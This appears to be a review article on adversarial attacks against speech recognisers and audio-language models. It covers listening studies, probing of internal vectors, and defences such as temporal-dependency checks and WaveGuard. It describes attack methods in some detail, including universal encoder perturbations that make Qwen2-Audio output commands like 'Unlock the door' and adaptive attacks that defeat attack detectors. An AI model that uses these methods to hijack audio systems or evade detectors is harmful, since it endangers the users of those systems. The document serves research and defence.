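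Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, shows that PESQ can rank codecs differently from a measure of the waveform. Shi compressed synthetic speech with several codecs, then ranked the codec settings by average PESQ and by average SI-SDR, a relative of SNR that ignores changes in overall volume. On one speech collection, MP3 at 8 kilobits per second came fifth out of 12 on SI-SDR but last on PESQ. EnCodec, a neural codec, at 3 kilobits per second came last on SI-SDR but ninth on PESQ. At equal SI-SDR, neural codecs scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher on PESQ than MP3 and Opus.

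No one listened to Shi's recordings, so the comparison doesn't show which measure was closer to human judgement. It also used ordinary compression rather than attacks. But it shows that a researcher could make the same change look mild or severe by choosing the measure. MP3 at 8 kilobits per second also did the most damage to one of his classifiers, which identified the system that generated the speech. The SI-SDR ranking didn't predict this.

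An attacker can also fool a neural network that estimates speech quality without the original recording. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* demonstrates this on one such network. Adversarial training cut the resulting errors by more than half but didn't eliminate them.

An attacker can fit a formula to listeners' judgements instead of relying on a general one. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) did this for music in *Perception-Aware Attack*. They asked people to rate how different altered music sounded from the original, and used regression to predict the ratings from the changes in the signal. Their attack on YouTube's copyright detector then searched for alterations with the smallest predicted difference. They report that the resulting music sounded better than music altered by earlier attacks. However, a fitted model is reliable only for the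 kinds of changes that people rated, and a search that minimises the predicted difference may find changes for which the prediction is wrong. People therefore still need to listen to the final clips. Vadillo said in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

### Speech that people call noise

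Some attacks leave the machine's answer correct but make the sound unintelligible to people. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues synthesised voice commands that the speech recogniser CMU Sphinx transcribed correctly but people heard as noise. The method chooses features that Sphinx matches to the command's speech sounds, generates audio with those features, and keeps each sound as short as possible. No one who tried to transcribe the strongest version succeeded, and the researchers wrote that listeners "believed our audio was not speech".

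Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, suspected that transcription was too demanding a test. They created new clips with the same method, and a supporting study after their main experiments confirmed the original finding. People who could play each clip once transcribed 0.6% of the clips correctly, and people who could replay them freely transcribed none correctly. Both groups transcribed ordinary synthetic speech correctly at least 97% of the time.

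In the five main experiments, participants chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each experiment had 100 people online, and the analysis left out those who failed attention or sound checks.

| Experiment | Task | Listeners analysed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose which of two clips contains speech | 56 | 70.6% |
| 2 | Say whether a single clip contains speech | 83 | 62.2% |
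| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 70 | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, with the words shown only after the clip | 77 | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 80 | 64.6% |

Experiment 1 paired each speech clip with the same clip played backwards, which has the same length, loudness and frequencies. Almost 93% of the listeners were right more often than wrong. A repeat with five of the original 2016 clips gave 68.9%. In experiment 2, people had to decide whether a single clip was speech, without another to compare it with, and they still did better than chance.

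Reversing a sound also changes how it starts and fades, so people might have passed these two tests without understanding anything. Experiment 3 therefore tested comprehension. Listeners heard a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "It is no use crying over spilled", and chose between "milk" and the ending of another phrase. Lepori and Firestone picked the 20 phrases that people most often recognised as speech in experiment 2, so listeners may have done somewhat better than they would with typical clips.

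Seeing "milk" on the screen could have helped people hear the rest of the phrase. In experiment 4, the two words appeared only after the clip ended. When listeners didn't replay the clip, they still chose correctly 69.8% of the time.

Someone who caught only "crying" could have guessed "milk", but the clips in experiment 5 contained sums such as "six minus two", in which every word matters. A listener who heard only "minus" might still favour the smaller answer. Lepori and Firestone found that people were right on 67.8% of the trials in which this strategy gives the wrong answer. Hearing the operation and one number wouldn't have ruled out the wrong option on these trials either, so people must sometimes have understood the whole sum.

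Listeners didn't understand the commands very often. They picked the correct one of two options in 64.6% of trials, which means they knew the answer in about 29% if they guessed in the rest. Sphinx could transcribe the commands in full, while people needed options to choose from, so a large gap remains. Still, the experiments refute the claim that people hear only noise.

People don't always recognize the phrase hidden in attacked audio, even when it is among the options they are given. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played six clips to 25 listeners and offered them a choice of eight phrases. On each of five clips, at most two listeners picked the hidden phrase, which is no better than guessing.

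### Does a single label underestimate a machine?

Lepori and Firestone argue that people know more than they freely report. A listener asked to describe a sound has to decide what is worth mentioning and how sure to be before saying it. People also have some knowledge they can't report at all. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they can't tell how a line is oriented, yet answer correctly when asked to choose between horizontal and vertical. A narrow question leaves the person less to decide and can reveal partial knowledge.

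They leave open whether the same applies to machines. A classifier doesn't hold back an answer because it is unsure what the experimenter wants, so that part of the argument applies only to people. The more general point still applies to classifiers, because a label contains far less information than the model's vectors can hold. A keyword classifier already chooses from a fixed list, but its choice may not answer the right question.

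A speech recogniser is more like the listeners who had to transcribe the commands. It would be possible to give it a choice as well. Suppose an attack makes a recogniser output "open the front door" for two recordings, a and b, which actually contain the sentences A and B. The recogniser can still calculate the probability of A and of B for each recording, and an experimenter can compare them:

D = [ln P(A | a) − ln P(B | a)] − [ln P(A | b) − ln P(B | b)]

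If the first difference is 10 and the second is −1, D is 11. A positive D means the recogniser still favours each sentence more for the recording that contains it. The subtraction cancels any general bias towards one sentence, much as Lepori and Firestone used each missing word once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. A consistently positive D over many pairs would be evidence that the original words still influence the model's own readout.

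Failure would be harder to interpret, particularly after an untargeted attack, which directly lowers the probability of the correct sentence. The readout might then rank the wrong sentence higher even though the encoder's vectors still contain information about the right one. A probe could detect that information but couldn't show whether the recogniser uses it. A person who answers a two-choice question has used the information to choose.

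The argument also requires giving people and machines equally difficult tasks, whether the test is about understanding a command or noticing a perturbation. If people choose between two options while machines have to transcribe everything, the test will make people look better, just as the earlier tests made them look worse.

### When listeners disagree

Comparing a model with human hearing is harder when people hear the same recording differently. In 2018, internet users disagreed about a short recording of one word, which some clearly heard as "laurel" and others as "yanny". The speaker had recorded the word "laurel" for an online dictionary. Emphasising the low frequencies makes more people hear "laurel", and emphasising the high ones makes more people hear "yanny", so what people hear depends on their loudspeakers as well as their hearing.

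If the label should match what the speaker said, "yanny" is an error, because the speaker said "laurel." But many people also hear "yanny," so the error doesn't show that the model hears differently from humans. A slight change in the balance of frequencies that flips the model's label might also flip what a person hears, so it would be misleading to count it as an attack that fools only machines.

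One could instead compare the model's probabilities with the proportion of people who hear each word. But a population split evenly between "laurel" and "yanny" may consist entirely of people who are sure of what they heard, so a model that gives each word a probability of 50% could match the population without matching any individual in it. A more informative test would gradually shift the balance from low to high frequencies and check whether the model changes its answer over the same range as people.

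A listener who hears only noise in a clip can hear a sentence in it after getting a hint. Lepori and Firestone note that people find an obscured command surprisingly easy to hear when they know what it is supposed to be. Researchers therefore have to specify what listeners knew beforehand.

Most recordings are much less ambiguous, but Vadillo and Santana's listeners misidentified about 8% of the unaltered commands. For clips like these, researchers need to know how listeners label the original before they can treat a changed label as evidence that humans and machines hear differently.

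## What survives inside the model when the answer is wrong

Suppose an attack makes a keyword classifier output "go" for a recording of "stop", and a probe trained on the classifier's internal vectors still returns "stop". It is tempting to conclude that the classifier heard the right word and reported the wrong one. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model's label is wrong.
2. A probe can decode the original sound from the model's internal vectors.
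3. Therefore the model perceived the sound and misreported it.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. An attacked waveform is nearly identical to the original, so a better speech recogniser could decode "stop" from it, but a list of 16,000 samples doesn't perceive words. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false when both premises are true: that the model, rather than the probe, picked out the word, and that the model's output normally depends on the information the probe found.

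### What a probe can add

Researchers usually keep the probe from doing too much of the work by making it linear. For ten words, such a probe computes

p(word | h) = softmax(U · h + b)

where h is an internal vector and training sets the weights U and b. The probe can only weight and add the numbers in h. If it identifies words in new recordings, the model's layers must already have done most of the difficult work, such as allowing for when the word starts and who is speaking. A linear probe on the raw samples would do badly, because those differences change almost every sample.

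Testing the probe on new recordings is important because a linear probe trained on 1,000 clips, each represented by a vector of 1,280 numbers, can normally fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on those clips is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode the property being probed. Even on new clips, a probe for anger may be detecting loudness if angry speakers are louder. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form that no linear probe can read.

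Probe results are harder to interpret on attacked clips. A probe trained on ordinary clips may fail because the attack has shifted the vectors, even if the word would be easy to decode after correcting for the shift. A probe trained on attacked clips can correct for it, but if each clip has its own perturbation, the probe may learn to recognise the perturbations instead of the word, as could have happened with the bird classifiers. Universal perturbations avoid this problem because every clip gets the same δ. Since δ then carries no information about which word is in the clip, anything a probe decodes about the word must come from the original recording.

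### How far an attack moves each layer

Researchers can also follow an attack through a network without a probe, by measuring how much each layer's output changes. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) does this for an attack that removes sound instead of adding it. The attack software splits a recording into components, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It queries the recogniser up to 15 times to find the least it can discard and still get a wrong transcript. The perturbation is the discarded part with its sign reversed. The paper's title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

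The attack assumes that recognisers rely on faint parts of speech that people don't need. In a listening test, 61 people transcribed a partly altered phone call. Their accuracy averaged 98% on the unaltered parts and 90% on the altered ones. Abdullah and colleagues treat this as no difference because the p-value of 0.024 was above their strict threshold of 0.01. That reading is too generous to the attack, because missing a strict threshold is not evidence that the difference is zero.

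In another version, the attack altered a single speech sound in a sentence, about 31 milliseconds on average. The speech service Wit then transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". Nearly all of the sentence was intact in the recording, so the missing words are better evidence of how the recogniser uses context than of how those words sounded. However, as with the sound that silences Whisper, the words may not have been intact in the vectors.

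To find where the damage arises, Abdullah and colleagues ran original and attacked recordings of single words through an open-source copy of Deep Speech 2, a recogniser with convolutional layers followed by recurrent ones, which carry information from one frame to the next. For each layer l, they computed the relative change

Δ_l = ‖h_l(x) − h_l(x')‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

h_l(x) is the layer's output for the original recording x, and h_l(x') is its output for the attacked one. The change was largest in the convolutional layers, especially the upper ones. It fell in the recurrent layers but stayed above zero up to the final output. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the vulnerability and that the recurrent layers use context to partly correct the damage.

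A falling Δ doesn't necessarily mean that later layers recover the word and only the last step goes wrong, because Δ divides the change by the full length of the vector, and much of that length may have nothing to do with the word. Suppose that in one layer the vectors for all words share a component of length 20, while the part that identifies the word has length 2. Replacing that part with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the vector by about 2.8 and gives a Δ of 0.14. In a layer without the shared component, the same replacement gives a Δ of 1.41. The word is equally lost in both layers, even though Δ is ten times larger in the second. Dividing the change by the usual distance between the vectors of different words, as in the ratio R that Engstrom and colleagues suggested, would make layers easier to compare.

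### Attention is not evidence of hearing

In a transformer, attention determines how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured attention in VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos using their pictures and sound. They attacked only the sound, with a ten-second universal perturbation that repeats for longer videos. They optimised the perturbation for several aims, such as changing the audio encoder's vectors or drawing more attention to the audio.

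The table shows results on multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Attention is averaged over the language model's 28 layers and uses the paper's own scale. The last column is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Aim of the attack | Attention to audio | Answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.0 | – |
| Change the encoder's vectors | 13.6 | 89% |
| Reduce attention to the pictures | 14.0 | 19% |
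| Increase attention to the audio | 21.5 | 56% |
| All aims combined | 29.2 | 96% |

The combined attack raised attention to the audio in every layer, to between 26 and 30. Hussain and colleagues suggest that this is why it worked so well. But the attack was designed partly to increase that attention, so some rise was expected. The second and third rows are more informative, because attention to the audio was almost the same in both, yet one attack made 89% of the correct answers wrong and the other only 19%. Attention therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the model can still use what is in the sound.

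Attacks on attention to the audio made 40% of answers wrong when they targeted only the first ten layers and 2% when they targeted only the last ten. For attacks on the layers' internal vectors, the figures were 33% and 3%. The paper reports that targeting all the layers together increases success substantially. This is true for attention to the audio, but for the internal vectors the success rate was only 15%, less than half the rate for the first ten layers. The early layers do seem easier to exploit, perhaps because disturbing them affects every later layer.

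The claim that the audio encoder is the critical weak point is less well supported. It rests on comparing the 89% with the 10% reached by an attack that directly lowered the probability of the correct answer. That attack reached 87% and 93% in longer runs or with other training sets, so the original gap may reflect how hard each attack was to optimise.

The loudness of these perturbations is a bigger problem for the argument about misreporting. The combined perturbation had about four times the power of the original sound, and the perturbation aimed at the encoder had about one and a half times, as measured by a version of signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall volume. The search for each perturbation also started from a recording of bells. A model that answered as if it heard bells might therefore have been right about the sound it received.

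Lost information can't easily account for every wrong answer, however. The combined attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. Even with ten choices per question, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Either the model often output something that wasn't one of the choices, or it systematically picked wrong ones. Its wrong answers also had an average confidence of 0.85, compared with 0.93 without the attack, so its confidence gave little sign that anything was wrong.

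### When the encoder's vectors describe another sentence

The argument works best if the attack changes only the last step and leaves the encoder's representation of the sound intact. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) instead attacked Qwen2-Audio through its encoder, which comes from Whisper, and built the perturbation without using the language model.

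They first synthesised a recording of a target sentence, such as "Unlock the door", and stored the encoder's vectors for it. They then searched for a single δ, with no sample larger than 0.02, that would make the vectors for any recording point in the same directions as the stored ones. The loss, averaged over many recordings, was

(1/L) · Σ_t [1 − cos(A_t, B_t)]

where A_t is the encoder's vector for the attacked recording at position t, B_t is the stored vector at the same position, and L is the number of positions. The loss is zero if every vector points exactly the same way as its target.

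They tested the perturbations on recordings they hadn't used to build them, 1,000 from each of three collections. An attack counted as successful only if the model's transcript matched the target sentence, though for "Hey Qwen" they also accepted other spellings of the name. The average success rates were 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise with the same limit never produced any of the sentences.

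"Misreported" seems the wrong word for these errors. The language model received vectors resembling those of "Unlock the door" and wrote "Unlock the door", as it should. Any mistake happened earlier, in the encoder.

Information about the original speech could still have survived, because the attack can work without the loss reaching zero. If the average cosine were 0.9, the part of each vector at right angles to its target would still be about 44% as long as the whole vector, since √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. That part would be large enough to carry traces of the speaker and the words. Ziv and colleagues measured the transcripts and did not test for these traces. Their attack would suit such a test well because it adds the same perturbation to every recording.

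Even if a probe recovered the original sentence, making both premises of the argument true, it would be misleading to conclude that the model perceived the audio correctly and only reported it falsely. The encoder would also have represented a sentence nobody said, and more strongly than the original.

In the bird classifiers, attacks on the encoder's vectors destroyed the visible groups of species, while attacks on the output left some of them. This also suggests that what survives depends on what the attacker optimised, so a finding about one attack may not hold for another on the same model.

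### Image classifiers whose middle layers kept the true class

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found this pattern in image classifiers. They attached small classifiers to the layers of an image network and attacked the network's final output. The classifiers on the middle layers often still predicted the true class. Their defence builds on this finding by combining predictions from several layers for copies of the image at several resolutions.

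The defence did well in their own tests. Later in 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues reported that much of this apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and that an adaptive attack removed most of it. The original observation can still be correct, because an attacker who aims only at the final output has no reason to disturb the middle layers, so the true class may remain there. Once the defence also uses the middle layers to choose the label, the attacker has a reason to change them. A defender therefore can't assume that the information that survived the first attack will survive every attack.

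### Ordinary errors with the answer still inside

Audio-language models often give wrong answers about ordinary, unattacked recordings. These errors allow a cleaner test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds, because no perturbation complicates the comparison, but they can't show what an attack does to the vectors.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, connected five audio encoders, one at a time, to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the connecting projector on transcription, descriptions of everyday sounds and emotion recognition. They then gave each system multiple-choice questions from 15 collections of recordings and compared its answers with those of linear probes on the encoder. The table shows some results for the Whisper small encoder.

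| Task | Probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in speech (IEMOCAP) | 69% | 58% |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | 100% | 53% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 90% | 31% |
| Musical notes (NSynth) | 97% | 14% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 83% | 38% |

With the Whisper tiny encoder, the gap for musical notes was also about 83 percentage points. For tasks other than transcription, probe accuracy rose between the encoder and the projector, and most of the gain remained at the final layer of the language model.

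Jo and colleagues also compared distances between vectors, which requires no trained probe. With the Whisper small encoder, the language model's output vectors for two speakers saying the same sentence were on average 0.90 times as far apart as those for one speaker saying two different sentences. The system had therefore kept some information about the voice rather than reducing the speech to text.

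#### Retraining only the answer letters

The language model answers by outputting a letter. Its score for each letter is the product of the final internal vector h and that letter's 2,560 weights. Jo and colleagues retrained only these weights, about 10,000 to 26,000 per task, separately for each of six tasks. Averaged over the tasks, this raised accuracy on clips outside the training set by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the encoder.

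They present this as causal evidence that the readout is at fault, and they distinguish it from a probe because the new weights remain part of the model's own output. But a linear probe on h also gives each answer a set of weights and trains them on labelled examples to score the correct answer highest. Retraining the letters' weights differs only in starting from the old weights and leaving the result in the model. It proves that a small repair at the end would work, but that repair includes teaching the model, from labelled examples, which vectors go with which answer.

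The distinction matters most for music. When Jo and colleagues added the audio to the question, accuracy on the speech tasks rose by 27 to 74 percentage points, but on two music tasks it hardly rose or even fell. The system may never have learned to connect those musical sounds with answers. Similarly, someone who never learned the names of instruments may clearly hear that an oboe and a clarinet differ but still fail a test that asks for their names. It would be odd to say that this person knew the answer and misreported it.

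Jo and colleagues also report that fine-tuning the language model's inner layers gave limited and inconsistent gains. But they measured those gains on transcription, emotion recognition and sound descriptions, not on the multiple-choice tasks where retraining the letters helped so much. With one encoder, fine-tuning cut the word error rate from 20.8% to 10.7%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the inner layers were already working well.

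They treat a probe's accuracy as an upper bound on what the model could use, but their results include an exception. A linear probe on the WavTokenizer encoder identified only 25% of spoken keywords, while the full system answered 47% correctly. The later layers evidently extracted something that the probe couldn't. So if a probe fails on an attacked clip, the original word may still be present inside the model.

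#### A bad choice, or scores that never had the information

A model can lose information between its final vector and its answer in more than one way. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five audio-language models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. They tested each model on two collections of recordings, giving ten combinations. For each answer, they recorded the model's scores for the four options and the internal vector that produced those scores.

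The model's scores may separate the emotions well even when the highest score gives the wrong answer. Suppose an angry clip gets 5.0 for "neutral" and 4.6 for "angry", while a neutral clip gets 5.5 and 3.9. The model outputs "neutral" for both, but the scores are much closer for the angry clip, and subtracting 1 from every "neutral" score would make both answers correct. Peng and Nuchged call this kind of loss a decision-rule gap.

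Alternatively, the scores may hardly reflect the emotion, although a probe can find it elsewhere in the vector. No adjustment of the scores can fix that. To tell these cases apart, they compared the model's own answers with a classifier trained only on the differences between the four scores, and with another trained on the full vector:

total gap = (accuracy from scores − accuracy of answers) + (accuracy from vector − accuracy from scores)

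They tested both classifiers on speakers who hadn't appeared in the training data. Across the ten combinations, the models answered 47.4% of the questions correctly on average, and the classifier that used the full vector reached 75.2%. These are some of the results for CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech:

| Model | Model's answers | Classifier on the scores | Classifier on the full vector |
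|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53% | 73% | 87% |
| Phi-4-MM | 28% | 35% | 72% |

"Perceived but misreported" describes many of Qwen2-Audio's errors fairly well. The model's scores contained most of the information, but a poor rule for choosing among them discarded it. Phi-4-MM's scores contained little more information than its answers did, so almost everything the probe found was in the part of the vector that could not affect the choice.

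Peng and Nuchged also corrected the scores without using the right answers. They measured each model's bias towards each option across a whole set of clips and adjusted the scores to cancel it. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations, by 1 to 14 percentage points, closing 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. The correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were in these collections, so it would lower accuracy on recordings of mostly neutral speech.

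#### Swapping part of a vector

To test whether the models used the hidden information, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which the same person says the same sentence with different emotions. They replaced part of the vector for one recording with the corresponding part of the other and let the model continue:

h_new = h_a + P_S · (h_b − h_a)

h_a and h_b are the vectors for recordings a and b, and P_S selects the part to replace. If the emotion in that part affects the answer, the model should now tend to give the emotion of recording b.

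They made the swap in a layer before the output. In one version, they swapped along the four directions that line up with the model's scores for the options. In another, they swapped along four directions outside these, from which a trained classifier could identify the emotion. They compared both with swaps along four random directions.

In all ten combinations, swapping the directions that line up with the scores changed the answer more often than the random swap, by 2 to 36 percentage points. The models made little use of the emotion that was readable in the other directions. Swapping those never added more than about 2 points, and it reliably moved answers towards the other recording's emotion in only one combination.

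The results for that one combination, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, suggest that the stage of processing matters. Peng and Nuchged repeated the swap at eight depths. Swapping the directions outside the readout had hardly any effect at layer 16, the greatest effect at layer 20, and a smaller effect closer to the output. The swap at layer 20 moved the final scores towards the other emotion, but usually too little to change which score was highest. An experiment that counts only changed answers would therefore miss information that shifts the scores without changing the answer.

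Four directions are also a small part of a large vector. The models might use emotional information that is spread over many more directions, or combined in ways that a linear swap doesn't capture. But the weak effects show that the models made little use of these four, so decoding information with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Peng and Nuchged also removed from the selected directions whatever simple acoustic measurements could predict, and their classifiers' accuracy fell by between 4 and 26 percentage points. Some of the apparent emotion recognition was therefore recognition of simpler properties that accompany emotion in acted speech. After the strictest removal, accuracy was still between 35% and 75%, compared with 25% for guessing, so these measurements don't explain all of the accuracy.

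### Testing an attacked model for use as well as presence

The same combination of methods would suit attacked audio. A researcher could add one universal perturbation to many keyword recordings, check that the labels are wrong, and train a probe on every layer to recover the original words. A second set of probes, trained on recordings with equally loud random noise, would show how much of any lost information was due to the perturbation's fitted pattern and how much to its loudness.

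To test whether the model still uses a surviving trace of "stop", the researcher could then replace that trace with one from a recording of another word, with the same perturbation added, and compare all ten scores before and after the swap. If the score for "stop" falls, the trace was contributing to the output, even if "go" has the highest score both times. If no score changes, the rest of the model doesn't use what the probe found, at least in those directions.

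In the last layer of a simple keyword classifier, some of these results are known in advance, because a trace at right angles to the readout's weights doesn't affect the output. Such a trace fully counts as surviving information, but it couldn't have affected the label even without the attack. To test for misreporting, the swap has to be made in an earlier layer, where later layers might still turn the trace towards the readout or discard it.

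## Getting the original label back from attacked audio

A recovery experiment uses only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a probe reads its internal vectors. The researcher slightly alters the attacked clip, for example by adding noise or compressing it, then runs the model again and checks whether the original label returns. If x' is the attacked clip, f the model and g the alteration, the experiment compares f(x') with f(g(x')).

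The same comparison can detect attacks even when nobody knows the correct label. Ordinary clips usually keep their label after a mild alteration, so a changed label suggests an attack. Most researchers who use this design want to defend a model rather than find out what it registers, and a defence can work well without answering that question.

### Noise, compression and echoes

In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) reused attacked clips from their earlier study of five sound classifiers, with very quiet perturbations (average SNRs of 50 to 56 decibels). They compressed the clips as MP3s, lowered the sampling rate and raised it again, added white noise, or added the echo of a large hall. The table gives some of the results in per cent, averaged over models and attacks.

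| Alteration | Ordinary clips that kept their label | Attacked clips: original label returned | Attacked clips: wrong label stayed | Attacked clips: a third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 20 dB | 87 | 74 | 3 | 23 |
| White noise, 40 dB | 98 | 64 | 32 | 5 |
| White noise, 60 dB | 99.8 | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| Hall echo | 83 | 67 | 4 | 29 |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 94 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 99.9 | 16 | 84 | 1 |
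| Resampling to 8 kHz | 55 | 42 | 28 | 30 |

The second column is needed to judge the third. Noise at 20 decibels changed the label of 13% of the ordinary clips, so even if it had cancelled every attack, it would have restored only about 87% of the original labels. It restored 74%, which is fairly close to that limit.

Noise at 60 decibels has about a tenth of the power of a perturbation at 50 decibels, yet it restored 18% of the original labels. Those clips must have barely crossed the decision boundary. Noise at 40 decibels restored 76% of the labels after DeepFool but only 51% after the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which goes further past the boundary. The recovery rate therefore partly depends on how far past the boundary the attack went.

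Recovery also depends on the model and the sound. Resampling to 20 kHz, which removes everything above 10 kHz, restored 98% of the original labels for the model that takes waveforms but 72% for the similar one that takes spectrograms. For another model, neither noise nor echo restored the label of any gunshot. Subramanian and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to survive these alterations.

### When the attacker expects the alteration

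Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested alterations to attacked audio in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. One rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256. This erases an attacker's change from 1,000 to 1,005, for example, because both values round to 1,024. On a keyword classifier, rounding cut the success rate of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack from 84% to 2.1%, and 64% of the attacked clips were given their original label again. Accuracy on ordinary clips hardly changed.

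An attacker who knows about the rounding can change samples by multiples of 256 instead. Changing the sample from 1,000 to 1,256 gives 1,280 after rounding, so rounding doesn't remove the change. Yang and colleagues built this into Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and it succeeded on 98% of LibriSpeech clips and all the Common Voice clips. Similar attacks on resampling and smoothing succeeded on 90% to 98% of clips.

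These attacks still worked, but they needed louder perturbations. The perturbation's peak rose from about 36 decibels below the speech's peak to about 21 below for resampling and only 9 to 11 below for rounding. Yang and colleagues say that listeners can ignore the extra distortion from the attack on rounding, which is hard to believe when its peak is about a third as high as the speech's.

### Comparing half a clip with the whole

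Yang and colleagues proposed temporal dependency as a better defence. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a clip, and the software compares this with the same number of words from the start of the full transcript. On unaltered audio the two should agree, because the first few words of a sentence don't depend much on whether the recording continues. But an attacker has fitted the perturbation to the whole clip. DeepSpeech's recurrent layers carry information backwards as well as forwards, so cutting off the rest of the clip also changes how the model processes the first part.

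In their example, DeepSpeech transcribed an ordinary clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". Compared with the first six words of the full transcript, one word is wrong, a word error rate of 17%. DeepSpeech transcribed an attacked clip as "this is an adversarial example" but its first half as "thes on adequate". All three words differ from "this is an", so the rate is 100%. A threshold of 50% would flag the attacked clip and pass the ordinary one.

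The half-clip transcript exposes the attack without recovering the original sentence. "Thes on adequate" looks more like a damaged version of the attacker's phrase.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance at every possible threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Splitting clips in half gave an AUC of 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech.

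They then tried to defeat their own detector. Perturbing only the first half of a clip succeeded 2% of the time, and attacking the halves separately and joining them failed. A third attack optimised one perturbation so that the full clip produced the target phrase and the first half produced the beginning of it. This attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.61 when the defender split the clip in half, but the AUC was 0.96 when the defender used the first two-thirds. An attacker who prepared for three splits reduced the AUC to between 0.63 and 0.67 for each, and to 0.79 when the defender picked a split at random.

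Yang and colleagues concluded that temporal dependency resists adaptive attacks, but their own results show a large drop in performance. Later researchers built a stronger attack by including several splits in its loss function. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that this attack fooled the detector every time with very little extra perturbation.

Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, pointed out another weakness. An attacker who changes "Alexa, please call the doctor" to "Alexa, please call the doorman" alters only the last word, so the beginning of the transcript may agree perfectly.

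Their alternative examines the recogniser's activations while it processes the attacked clip. For each activation, the software calculates how often ordinary clips produce a larger one, then searches for a group of activations that are all unusually high. In the best of four DeepSpeech layers, this separated attacked from ordinary LibriSpeech clips with an AUC of 0.98. In another layer the AUC was 0.04, so attacked clips nearly always looked less unusual than ordinary ones. Picking the best layer after the test makes 0.98 optimistic. For Qin and colleagues' masked attack on Lingvo, the best layer reached only 0.76. The method can show that the model is in an unusual state during the attack, but not which words the model still represents.

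### WaveGuard and its breaking point

WaveGuard transcribes a clip before and after an alteration and flags it if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold. It measures the difference in characters rather than words. Hussain and colleagues tried resampling, rounding and filtering, as well as two alterations that rebuild the sound from a compact description of it:

- Mel inversion converts the clip to a mel spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it.
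- Linear predictive coding describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random noise through the filter to make new speech.

Against attacks that did not account for WaveGuard, each alteration detected 95% to 100% of the clips meant to be transcribed as a phrase the attacker chose. Each detected 83% to 92% of clips with a universal perturbation, which distorts the original transcript instead of replacing it with a completely different phrase.

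WaveGuard often detected an attack without recovering the original sentence. Lingvo, the speech recognizer tested alongside DeepSpeech, transcribed one masked clip as "hey google", and four of the five alterations restored exactly what the speaker had said, "this is no place for you". Another clip came from the version of the attack designed to survive room echoes. Its target was "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and after mel inversion the transcript was "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". WaveGuard would flag both clips, but it did not recover the original sentence in the second, which was about finding something soon after dawn near some sand pits.

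Hussain and colleagues then attacked DeepSpeech with full knowledge of WaveGuard, using the loss

CTC loss(x + δ, target) + CTC loss(g(x + δ), target)

This is small only when the recogniser outputs the target both before and after the alteration. Where the alteration had no usable gradient, the attack used an approximate one. The middle column shows how far the perturbation's peak was below the speech's peak.

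| Alteration | Perturbation below speech | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 37 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 33 dB | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 29 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 15 dB | 0.48 |
| Linear predictive coding | 29 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 17 dB | 0.21 |

The three simpler alterations failed completely. Their AUCs were below 0.5 because the attacked clips' transcripts agreed more closely than those of ordinary clips. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding failed only once the perturbation's peak was more than 25 times as high as the one needed to fool DeepSpeech without WaveGuard.

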